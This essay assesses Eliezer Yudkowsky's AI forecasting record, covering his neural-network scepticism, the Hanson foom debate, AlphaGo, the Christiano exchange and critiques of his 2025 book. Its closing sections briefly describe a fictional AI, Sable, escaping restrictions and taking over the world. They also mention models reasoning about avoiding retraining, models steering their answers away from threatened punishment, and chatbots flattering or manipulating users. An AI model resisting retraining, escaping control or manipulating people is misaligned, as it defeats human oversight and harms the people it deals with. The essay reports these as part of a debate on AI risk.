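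The best evidence is Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He named neural networks among the techniques that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades", called them opaque, and said that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. His "nightmare scenario" was that the world would end up with mature, powerful and public AI techniques "which combine to yield non-Friendly AI", and that nobody could make them safe without redoing decades of research. ("Friendly AI" was his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people.) In a similar passage in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he responded to someone who had told him that neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. He answered that ignorance of how your AI works "is not good. It is bad", but he didn't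 dispute that neural networks solve problems.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for fearing that AI research would end up with powerful techniques that nobody fully understands. It did, and researchers now spend a lot of effort trying to find out what happens inside them. He gave no probability, so his warning counts for less than a forecast would, but it is closer to the present argument about extinction than anything he said about which technique would succeed.

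Opacity explains little about the other essays, though. "Logical or Connectionist AI?" mentions safety only in the aside about jello, and Yudkowsky even wrote there that a neural network is "more analyzable" than logical AI, because more of the real work happens inside the computer and less in the heads of the people typing in the rules. He probably thought both that neural networks were dangerous and that they wouldn't get very far.

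Some defenders suggest that he may have seen the promise of neural networks and kept quiet to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI. One critic replied that he could then have avoided the subject, but instead he repeatedly brought it up to mock it. He could also have written down his view and posted a hash of it, a short code that would have kept the text secret but let him prove later that it existed. Without such a record, the suggestion gives no reason to credit him with foresight.

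### What he said later

In his 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that people nudge towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working". He guessed that AI smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Transformers, invented in 2017, are the type of neural network behind today's language models. By including zero, he allowed that the existing approach might already be enough. That is very far from "never work", though he did not admit an error in that passage.

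Yudkowsky admitted an error in 2023 on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. He recalled saying that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general AI, and added that GPT-4 had already gone "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". He said people should notice such moments and say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

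He also said he had expected at least one more discovery after transformers, and then something that was clearly a general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had apparently used much the same design as GPT-3 with perhaps twenty times as much computing power, and the result was a system on the threshold, "neither here nor there". He said this was "not quite how I expected it to play out". He wondered whether GPT-5 might be unmistakably general, and said he was trying to avoid being wrong in the same way again.

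Transformers were introduced in 2017, so the mistake he admitted about stacking them dates from a time when deep learning was already working. The weakness of neural networks in 2008 doesn't excuse it. One participant in a later forum discussion remembered Yudkowsky saying on Facebook, between 2014 and 2017, that deep learning had changed his mind somewhat but that he still didn't see neural networks as the royal road to general AI. That is only one person's memory, but it fits what he told Fridman.

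His 2025 book with Soares warns about superintelligence built with roughly current methods, a warning that would have little point unless those methods might produce superintelligence. Whether he should also have changed his wider theory of the danger is a separate dispute.

### Scoring an attitude without a number

Unlike Yudkowsky's 95 per cent forecast for nanotechnology, his remarks on neural networks can't go straight into a likelihood ratio. A reader has to guess what he believed before comparing that belief with what happened.

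One critic on LessWrong suggested a sensible way to guess what Yudkowsky expected, which is to ask how likely he would have been to write each quotation if he expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he didn't. In an example with invented numbers, a doubtful Yudkowsky might have given neural networks a 10 per cent chance of reaching general intelligence by now, and an open-minded one 40 per cent.

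| What he wrote | Chance if doubtful | Chance if open-minded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until you know your idea will work, it won't" | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| "I'm no fan of neurons" | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Thirty years without success support no conclusion | 20% | 40% | 1/2 |
| Rules out logical AI flatly, but not neural networks | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |

The ratios multiply to 2, so a reader who began with no opinion should now think Yudkowsky twice as likely to have been doubtful as open-minded. His implied forecast is the weighted average of the two possibilities, 20 per cent (two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 40).

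If neural networks succeeded, someone who had publicly given them a 40 per cent chance would beat Yudkowsky by one bit, because the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.40. If Yudkowsky had published a forecast of 10 per cent, the ratio would have been 0.10/0.40 and he would have lost by two bits. In this example, not knowing what he believed halves the penalty.

In practice the evidence is even weaker. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the quotations are independent, but Yudkowsky wrote them within about a year, in the same mood and often about the same opponents. Critics and defenders will also put different numbers in the table, and neither side can show that the other's are wrong. The outcome is also vague because people disagree about what counts as general intelligence. In 2023, Yudkowsky could not decide whether GPT-4 qualified.

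Two participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether the lack of any record that Yudkowsky predicted deep learning should count against him. One argued that it should, because proof that he had privately predicted it would have raised everyone's opinion of him. The other preferred to mark down only people who had made wrong predictions. The first is right in principle, but the effect is tiny. If only one in twenty people who foresaw deep learning would have left a provable record, finding no record cuts the odds that a given person foresaw it by just 5 per cent.

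### How common was the doubt?

Gwern excused Yudkowsky mainly on the grounds that nearly everyone else got the timing wrong too, including Gwern himself. Gwern was interested in neural networks in 2008 because the human brain shows that some sort of network can be intelligent, but the best that even enthusiastic laboratories had done was win a contest on handwritten digits. He remembered almost everyone feeling that neural networks were a very long way off. He was relying on memory and had made the same mistake, so his account may be a little generous.

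Marvin Minsky had voiced a similar doubt much earlier, in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991). He sided with neither the researchers who hoped neural networks would quickly overtake symbolic AI nor those who thought symbols were the only way. Minsky was not a neutral observer, because he had co-written the 1969 critique that helped stop most neural network research for about a decade. But his position shows that Yudkowsky's contempt for the quarrel between the two camps was respectable among experts.

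A few people did better. Gwern named one exception, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because of trends in computing power. Gwern thought Legg was wrong about other important things, such as how much neuroscience would help. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a book in 1988 with a section headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Yudkowsky later said Moravec had predicted human equivalence for 2010, but a commenter who had argued with Yudkowsky about this could find no such prediction in the book. Moravec had given 2010 as the date when a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power.

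Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks barely lower his standing relative to a typical AI researcher of 2008, who doubted them too. They lower it noticeably more relative to Legg or Moravec. Garfinkel asks whether Yudkowsky deserves extra weight, and a mistake he shared with most of the field gives no reason to grant it, though it lowers his standing only slightly.

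## The Hanson debate and AlphaGo as tests of a theory of AI progress

Yudkowsky's remarks about neural networks are hard to score, partly because he was mocking a general attitude, not answering a rival forecast. But in late 2008 he argued for weeks with a specific opponent, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, about how the world would get from ordinary software to superhuman AI. They argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they had both written for, and debated again in person in 2011. MIRI then collected the exchange in a book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

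Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom", a "fast, local increase in capability" in which a single AI would become far smarter than anything else around in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would be enormously important and that an economy full of it would grow very quickly. But he expected many AIs and firms to grow together, with no single project outgrowing the rest of the world.

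Their disagreement matters for the extinction forecast. If one AI can overtake everyone within weeks, people will have little time to notice a mistake in its goals and nothing equally powerful to stop it. A slower takeoff could still end in catastrophe, but people would have more chances to prevent it.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that are good for improving other tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to keep doing this until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

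The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he saw no reason to expect AI to be different.

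Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools had not done enough to help people improve the tools themselves. He preferred the comparison with human brains. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but something in the design of the human brain let humans take over the planet. He reasoned that if evolution could have such a large effect by changing the architecture, or basic design, of a mind, a programmer or an AI could too.

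| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How many insights does superhuman AI still need? | About ten, perhaps only one or two important ones | A few large ones and a great many small ones |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than good algorithms | A great deal, since cheaper hardware makes old methods work |
| Who gets there? | One small team, or one AI | A wide industry whose members trade and copy |
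| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | A good enough architecture can quickly recreate most of it | Yes, this "content" is most of what makes humans powerful |

In the 2011 debate, the recurring image for Yudkowsky's side was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group runs an AI on modest hardware and it goes from human level to far beyond it overnight. This was also his plan, as the Singularity Institute had been asking for money to build a self-improving AI. He joked that the institute was the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion".

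The audience at the 2011 debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 after it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) put his "win" in quotation marks because contrarians usually gain votes at such events.

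### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post by a LessWrong user, scored the predictions in the book. For each dispute, the reviewer asked who would have been more surprised by events since 2008, a follower of Yudkowsky or a follower of Hanson. Using a single document made it harder to select only one side's mistakes, although the reviewer admitted to skimming the parts that seemed irrelevant.

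Hanson's worst miss was his judgment of Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand. Cyc stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a link between symbols, and a program draws conclusions from long chains of these links. Hanson praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot was important. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to understand a few simple mathematical objects and nothing about the real world. Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc was a dead end, and by 2011 Hanson had partly backed down.

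Another LessWrong commenter found two statements by Hanson that look even worse. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writings. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models learned from random human writings without needing Cyc, and feeding raw data into one architecture is roughly how companies begin training their most capable AI.

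The reviewer gave Yudkowsky a little more credit for expecting AI to arrive before whole-brain emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. Hanson had thought emulation slightly more likely to come first. The credit is small because both allowed for a very wide range of dates.

Hanson did much better on whether AIs could share knowledge and improvements. Yudkowsky argued that it would be very hard for AIs to trade what they had learned, because two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect be thinking in different languages. He also expected improvements to one AI to be of little use to another. Hanson answered that new technologies start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge, as cars did after the experiments with steam. AI did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer. An improvement to transformers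 now helps with speech, text and images, and engineers routinely reuse parts of one network in another.

The reviewer's most striking example is that people can merge two image generators by averaging their weights. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, because the method works for models that started as copies of the same network, and he had allowed that AIs with the same architecture and the same programmers might manage to share, "with a fair amount of work". He was still wrong about how much the whole industry would have in common.

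Computing power was the most important of the clear cases. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's if it had the right program. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The deep learning boom began the next year with AlexNet, an image-recognition network far larger than its makers could have trained without graphics chips. According to the reviewer, the computing power used for training then doubled every six months until 2020. Eight years at that rate is 16 doublings, or a factor of about 65,000.

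One commenter objected that any algorithm that works will work better with more computing power, so the trend should not have shocked Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI had needed so much hardware because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of any basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop could not run a human-level mind. But for the basement forecast to come true, somebody also had to find the program, and a claim about what ideal programmers could do is little help in predicting what actual companies will do.

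The reviewer left open how much AI depends on human knowledge and how many insights it requires. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson on the first question, but programs for some games do without human knowledge. The second question is even harder to settle. The reviewer thought that progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had come from what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as a hundred little things. A commenter answered that the main differences were more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and that the idea behind the transformer was very simple. The reviewer partly agreed and separated several questions that the debate had mixed together, such as whether progress comes in small steps, whether many people contribute to it, and whether the finished AI has an elegant design. Hanson looks better on whether many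 people contribute, and Yudkowsky on whether the design is elegant.

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. Someone who cares a lot about Cyc could call it a draw, and someone who cares mostly about hardware could say Hanson won easily. The reviewer also thought that Hanson's successes had come from ordinary economics, already tested on other industries, whereas Yudkowsky had reasoned from human evolution and skull sizes, using ideas with no track record of prediction.

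Gwern was amazed that anyone could see a decade of deep learning as a strong vindication of Hanson. Garfinkel, who had used the debate as one of his disputed examples, replied that he mostly didn't want to defend Hanson's performance. He only thought that Hanson had been closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and data, and that the arguments for the basement scenario had never justified much confidence.

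That conclusion is reasonable, and it gives no reason to favour Yudkowsky's other forecasts. It also gives little support to Hanson, whose probability of AI doom the reviewer put below 1 per cent. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that the two men mean different things by doom, and that some people would welcome a future in which AIs replace humanity and settle the stars.

### Yudkowsky's claim to have come off better

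Yudkowsky scored the debate differently. In a 2021 comment on LessWrong, he wrote that he had come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He argued that reality had gone past his own position in the direction away from Hanson's, because neural networks had needed even less architectural complexity than he had told Hanson they would, and had generalised more widely.

He has a point, given what Hanson said about raw data. But the argument depends on the choice of scale, and someone who chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that favours either man. Suppose that on a scale of how well simple designs generalise, Hanson is at 0, Yudkowsky is at 10 and the true value is 16. Yudkowsky was wrong by 6 and Hanson by 16, so Yudkowsky did better. On a scale of how much hardware AI needs, Yudkowsky might be at 0, Hanson at 10 and the true value again at 16, in which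 case Hanson did better.

There is also some doubt about what Yudkowsky originally said. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the remark. The book does contain a claim that human-level AI would have to work across many fields, but that is not a prediction that its architecture would be simple.

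Jotto, a forum user who had criticised Yudkowsky's record shortly before Garfinkel did, refused to count any of this as a track record because nobody had attached probabilities to it: "Log score or it didn't happen." (A log score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.) Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained that Jotto applied this strict standard to Yudkowsky's claimed successes but happily shared Garfinkel's equally informal list of failures. Bensinger was right that this was a double standard, since informal evidence should count both for and against Yudkowsky or not at all.

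### What AlphaGo did

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has too many possible moves for a computer to search the way chess programs do, and even experts often can't explain why a position is good. In 2014 Nick Bostrom wrote that if programs kept improving at the current rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with a search that tried possible continuations. It learned first from millions of positions in games between strong human players and then from games against itself.

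AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It used a single network, trained without human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

### What Yudkowsky said, and when

Yudkowsky first commented at length on 27 January 2016, after the news about Fan Hui but before the match with Lee. He wrote that AlphaGo's result was a sign that superhuman AI might be near, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or self-driving cars. He cited DeepMind's researchers for the view that AlphaGo was at least ten years ahead of the trend, and said that he had earlier named exactly this kind of result as a warning sign "in private conversation". Nobody can check that earlier statement, so it adds very little to his forecasting record.

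Yudkowsky did not forecast that AlphaGo would beat Lee. In 2021 he recalled that superforecasters had given it a 20 per cent chance and that he had not disagreed, though he became nervous in the last days and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. A commenter found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 per cent chance and Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64. Yudkowsky answered that both sites were open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters. He linked to one superforecaster but gave no figure for the group. If his memory was wrong, the forecasting crowd did better than he did on AlphaGo, and the match is poor evidence that standard forecasting methods fail on AI.

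He did make one good forecast during the match. While the first game was still in doubt, he tweeted that what would surprise him most was for either player to win by only three games to two. He thought AI passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability, so the program was unlikely to be almost exactly as strong as Lee on a date DeepMind had fixed in advance. If the two had been equally strong, a lopsided score (5–0 or 4–1 either way) would have had a 37.5 per cent chance. If one of them had a 90 per cent chance of winning each game, the figure would be about 92 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so the lopsided result gives him a modest advantage, roughly 1.3 bits, over someone who expected an even match.

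After the second game, he wrote a long post, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), and published it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He suggested that Lee had been losing slowly all along without anyone noticing, because AlphaGo plays to maximize its chance of winning rather than its margin. Professionals had thought that some of its moves were mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote "Ha ha" and compared them to people who believe they can spot errors in stock prices just by looking. He took this as a small illustration of facing a smarter opponent, where you may not know that anything is wrong until you have lost.

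Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game, after strange moves that really were mistakes. Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his post saying the loss had surprised him and had "at least partially invalidated" what he wrote. He now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs", and thought the period in which people can still exploit a machine's flaws might be longer than he had believed. He said MIRI had not thought much about such cases because they arise only if an AI does little or no self-improvement.

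He corrected himself quickly and publicly, and he had already written that it would take a few years to be sure. But the point he corrected was important, because a superhuman AI with exploitable flaws leaves people more room to fight back than the flawless opponent in his original post.

The same post contains his first claim of victory over Hanson. He wrote that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everybody else. As far as he knew, it had not worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and it had used hardly any of the detailed tricks in the best open-source ones. In his view, everything had gone as the "local" model predicted. Hanson replied in a blog post, *How Different AGI Software*, that a small team can of course make one product much better by working in secret, but that such large innovations are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones.

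### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's answer

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a better argument. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he pointed out that people had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and that DeepMind had discarded it all and got a stronger player. As he understood Hanson, the need for accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. He added that Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than all of them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. If simplifying an architecture could do that, very fast progress did not need the feedback loop of self-improvement on which he had based most of his case in 2008.

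Yudkowsky himself raised the obvious objection that Go is a closed world with known rules, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs, while the real world may contain facts that no amount of thinking can replace. He asked anyone who relied on this objection to write it down, so that people could watch for evidence against it. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting on slower progress.

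Hanson answered that the dispute had always been about whether one small system could beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not about single games. He wrote that computer science has always had simple tools that do one kind of job, such as sorting a list or fitting a straight line to data, superhumanly well. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and thought broad abilities would still take a very complicated combination of many tools. In his view, the best evidence would come from strong, broad systems, and the human brain was the only one so far.

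This was a fair reply about Go, but later evidence went partly against Hanson. A reader who found him more convincing than Yudkowsky was asked what would change their mind, and named long-run data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models have since roughly met that test, as each generation handles a wider range of tasks with much the same basic design. They also need enormous amounts of human writing, so by Hanson's own standard the best evidence now supports Yudkowsky on architecture and Hanson on content. It is also better evidence than AlphaGo Zero, because both men were arguing about general AI.

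### The argument with Christiano about Go and chess

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous growth. In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo should have surprised people with views like this. Christiano disagreed because he thought sudden jumps happen in areas where few people have been working, and hardly anyone had invested much in Go programs before DeepMind did.

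They then tried to measure the jump. The Elo system rates players so that someone 200 points ahead should win about 76 per cent of the time. Christiano's estimate went like this:

1. DeepMind's strongest Go program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
2. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' worth of progress.
3. It had taken about five years, which put DeepMind roughly 11 years ahead of schedule.
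4. At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences. That suggested seven to nine years.

Christiano first put the jump at five or six years, but after going through the numbers he settled on about ten, close to the figure Yudkowsky had quoted in January 2016. But he argued that most of the jump came after AlphaGo had caught up with humans. The old trend was about one handicap stone a year, and the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier. (A handicap stone is a head start for the weaker player.) Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked for a measure that made the past look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph of the trend dated from 2014.

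Chess could have tested Christiano's explanation. Programmers had worked hard on chess for decades, so if he was right, neural networks should have caused a smaller jump there than in Go. He asked Yudkowsky what he thought a graph of chess programs over time would look like. Yudkowsky guessed at a small jump for Deep Blue, then a levelling off, then another jump for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion. Christiano posted yearly ratings of chess programs, but the list ended with what he took to be the first version to use neural networks. He said he didn't know how large their full effect was, and they left the comparison there.

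Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as a point in his own favour while offering no forecasts that could go wrong. If they agreed about everything that would happen before the end, he argued, then neither could claim the better record. Yudkowsky did offer one prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a task to beating every human at it would keep getting shorter. Christiano also expected it to take years in future instead of the decades it had taken in chess and Go, so even this hardly separated them. (Their search for something to bet on eventually led to the Olympiad.)

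### What a theory has to rule out

Yudkowsky's serious reply to all this was that people can always find a smooth line through past events, and that after a catastrophe some survivor would draw one through that too. If gradualists can choose their graph afterwards, gradualism can explain any outcome. He could not remember anyone in AI predicting, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat professional Go players.

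Picking the jump afterwards also weakens the evidence. In a simple example with 20 areas of AI, a gradualist gives each area a 5 per cent chance of a sudden jump within five years, and someone who expects jumps gives each 20 per cent. If they both name Go in advance and Go jumps, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4, or two bits. If they instead wait and point to whichever area jumped, the gradualist would have given at least one jump a 64 per cent chance and the other forecaster 99 per cent, so the ratio is only about 1.5, or 0.6 bits.

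Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that he could not have said in 2015 that Go in particular would break above its trend, so AlphaGo counts in his favor by roughly the smaller figure. He also saw that betting on a portfolio of trends would fix this. In the example, the gradualist expects one jump in 20 trends and the other forecaster expects four, so counting the jumps would distinguish them fairly well. Nobody had written down a list of trends to bet on before AlphaGo.

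A better test of each theory is what it would have to rule out. Yudkowsky's 2008 picture is hard to reconcile with a world in which the best AI needs ever larger sums of money and rivals copy each advance within months. Hanson's is hard to reconcile with one simple design that learns a broad range of skills from raw text. Christiano said in 2021 that it would look crazy to him if a company spent $1 billion developing a technology and then suddenly earned $100 billion a year from it. A superhuman Go program would count little against any of these three views. A commenter on the scoring of the Hanson debate compared writing that readers later interpret as correct prediction to astrology. The comparison is harsh, but it describes most of the argument about AlphaGo quite well.

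### Costs, leads and speed since 2025

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single project to build general AI passed $50 billion, observers should start to suspect that Christiano's view was right and his own was wrong. At $10 trillion, he thought, the evidence might favour Christiano by about 20 to 1. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The comparison is loose, because the money is for many data centres and many models, but the sum is far beyond what a small team in a basement could spend. By Yudkowsky's own standard, the plan counts weakly against him.

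Leads between companies have also been short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched the reasoning system OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. Methods spread between companies much as Hanson said they would. But he also imagined an economy of specialised firms trading parts of minds with each other, whereas the strongest models come from a handful of companies that each train their own general system.

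Yudkowsky's forecasts have held up best on the speed of AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in Todd's scoring of the last 18 months, almost everyone had expected too little progress. But this is not yet foom, which requires one system to leave all the others behind within weeks. AI companies now use their own models to write code and help with research, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described in 2008 has begun, though in several large companies at once and with more hardware than he thought anyone would need.

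## The charge that the theory stayed the same when AI changed

By about 2008 Yudkowsky had worked out most of his case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. At the time he expected programmers to design it by hand. Companies instead trained neural networks, which he had thought unpromising, on huge amounts of human writing. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reaches much the same conclusion, and some critics infer that no evidence could have changed it. If they are right, we can learn very little about AI from the forecast, however sure Yudkowsky and Soares are.

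### Who makes the charge

Collier made this charge most fully in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book for the magazine Asterisk. Collier also worries about superintelligence, and thinks Yudkowsky's old argument makes sense on its own terms. In 2006 he assumed that people would craft an AI, and he expected its values to warp while it rapidly improved itself. The book starts from the fact that companies grow AIs through training, and predicts alien values because nobody can write morals directly into such a system. Collier's complaint is that the conclusion stayed the same even though the premise changed completely. Collier also noticed that people had already raised, by 2008, all five objections answered in the chapter on why alien values would be fatal, such as that the AI might find people useful or keep them as pets. Collier called the thesis "selectively permeable to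 evidence", because the book cites facts about current AI when they help its case and returns to pure theory when they don't.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), Mechanize's essay against the book, went further, claiming that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get AI this capable to act in a friendly way. According to the essay, they argued each time that their theory had been compatible with what happened all along. The essay leaves open whether they reinterpreted their old claims or had made claims too vague to be proved wrong.

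Other hostile reviewers thought the book offered too little evidence. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, Chilson (2026) objected that the book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes any sufficiently intelligent system dangerous by definition. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also found the case unproven, and The Argument's reviewer thought the weakest part was the book's account of how a lab might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Only Collier and the Mechanize essay criticize the record itself, by claiming that evidence arrived and the theory stayed the same.

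Some admirers drew the opposite lesson from the same history. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended the book and wrote that, since he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, the least he could do was update his views. That credits them for worrying early but doesn't address whether they have changed their minds since. In the newsletter Changing Lanes, a reviewer moved towards their view when he reposted his review of the book, citing an experiment in which AI models made positive judgements about 74 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the time after being told that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". He thought the models were steering by expected consequences, which falls short of having a goal but points in that direction.

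### How a conclusion can survive a failed forecast

Suppose a surveyor warns that a planned house will subside because it will stand over an old mine. The surveyor expects the builder to use brick, but the builder uses timber. The surveyor was wrong about the brick, but the mine that prompted the warning is still there. If the surveyor had also worried about the weight of the brick, though, the switch to timber should make him a little less confident in the warning. And if ten years then pass without a crack, and the surveyor says the mine just hasn't collapsed yet, the owner may start to wonder whether he would accept anything as evidence that the house is safe.

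A few questions help to tell a sturdy conclusion from one that nothing can touch:

- Did the forecaster say beforehand that the conclusion didn't need the premise that failed?
- If the premise gave some support, did losing it lower the forecaster's confidence?
- If bad news raises the forecaster's confidence, does good news lower it?
- Can the forecaster name an observation that would change the conclusion?

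Yudkowsky and Soares do well on some of these and badly on others, depending on which part of the theory is in question.

### The claim that the design never mattered

Collier expected the authors to answer that the danger of superintelligence does not depend on any particular design. The core of their argument is short:

1. An AI far better than people at achieving goals will get what its goals favour.
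2. Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals that people intend.
3. Almost any other goal is easier to achieve without keeping people alive.

Neural networks don't appear in any of the steps. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a passage of the book that Barnett and colleagues quote that a mature AI's preferences are extremely unlikely to match ours, "no matter how it was trained". They think training makes the second step harder, because engineers adjust a vast number of weights without seeing which motives form. Yudkowsky already had this worry in 2008, before deep learning succeeded, when he warned about powerful techniques that nobody understood. His mistake about neural networks therefore does little to weaken the argument.

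The design of AI systems can also make matters better. Collier pointed out that today's most capable systems learn from human text, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. So far, their failures have resembled familiar human behavior. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps customers, and Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Companies have learned to prevent most of this. When Collier wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

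Collier agreed with the authors that such fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but objected that they used present systems as evidence of danger and left out the fixes. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it does not show that the theory is wrong.

### What they did change

Some of MIRI's views did change. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence but later campaigned against building one, and in 2023 he admitted that he had underestimated what transformers could do. MIRI has also given up on solving the problem in time by research alone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher there, wrote that MIRI's greatest hope is now a global ban, which would give that research time to catch up.

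MIRI also failed to predict how early AI would learn to use language. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that he would have to remember the line. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes him calling this "an update to some of our models of AI".

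Yudkowsky's stated probability of doom has changed too, from around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, as he remembers it, to 99.5 per cent. Harms attributes the pessimism at MIRI to years of looking hard for solutions and finding none. Those failures are evidence, but outsiders have trouble checking it because they didn't see the attempts. The conclusion also became more extreme over a period in which, according to the critics, AI turned out friendlier than MIRI had expected.

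### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

The book barely defends a fast takeoff, which was central to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Collier thought the case for certain doom failed without it, since gradual progress would give people more than one try. Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version of Collier's review, replied that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, and Harms agreed.

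In an exchange on LessWrong, Collier withdrew the original wording about an intelligence explosion as inaccurate, but maintained that the argument needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. The book's fictional AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours, realises that it can escape its restrictions, and takes over the world within months. A defender replied that Sable only does more of what real models already do, and that the book describes models in 2024 thinking about how to avoid retraining. Collier asked why, in that case, nothing engineers learned from the earlier models would help them contain Sable.

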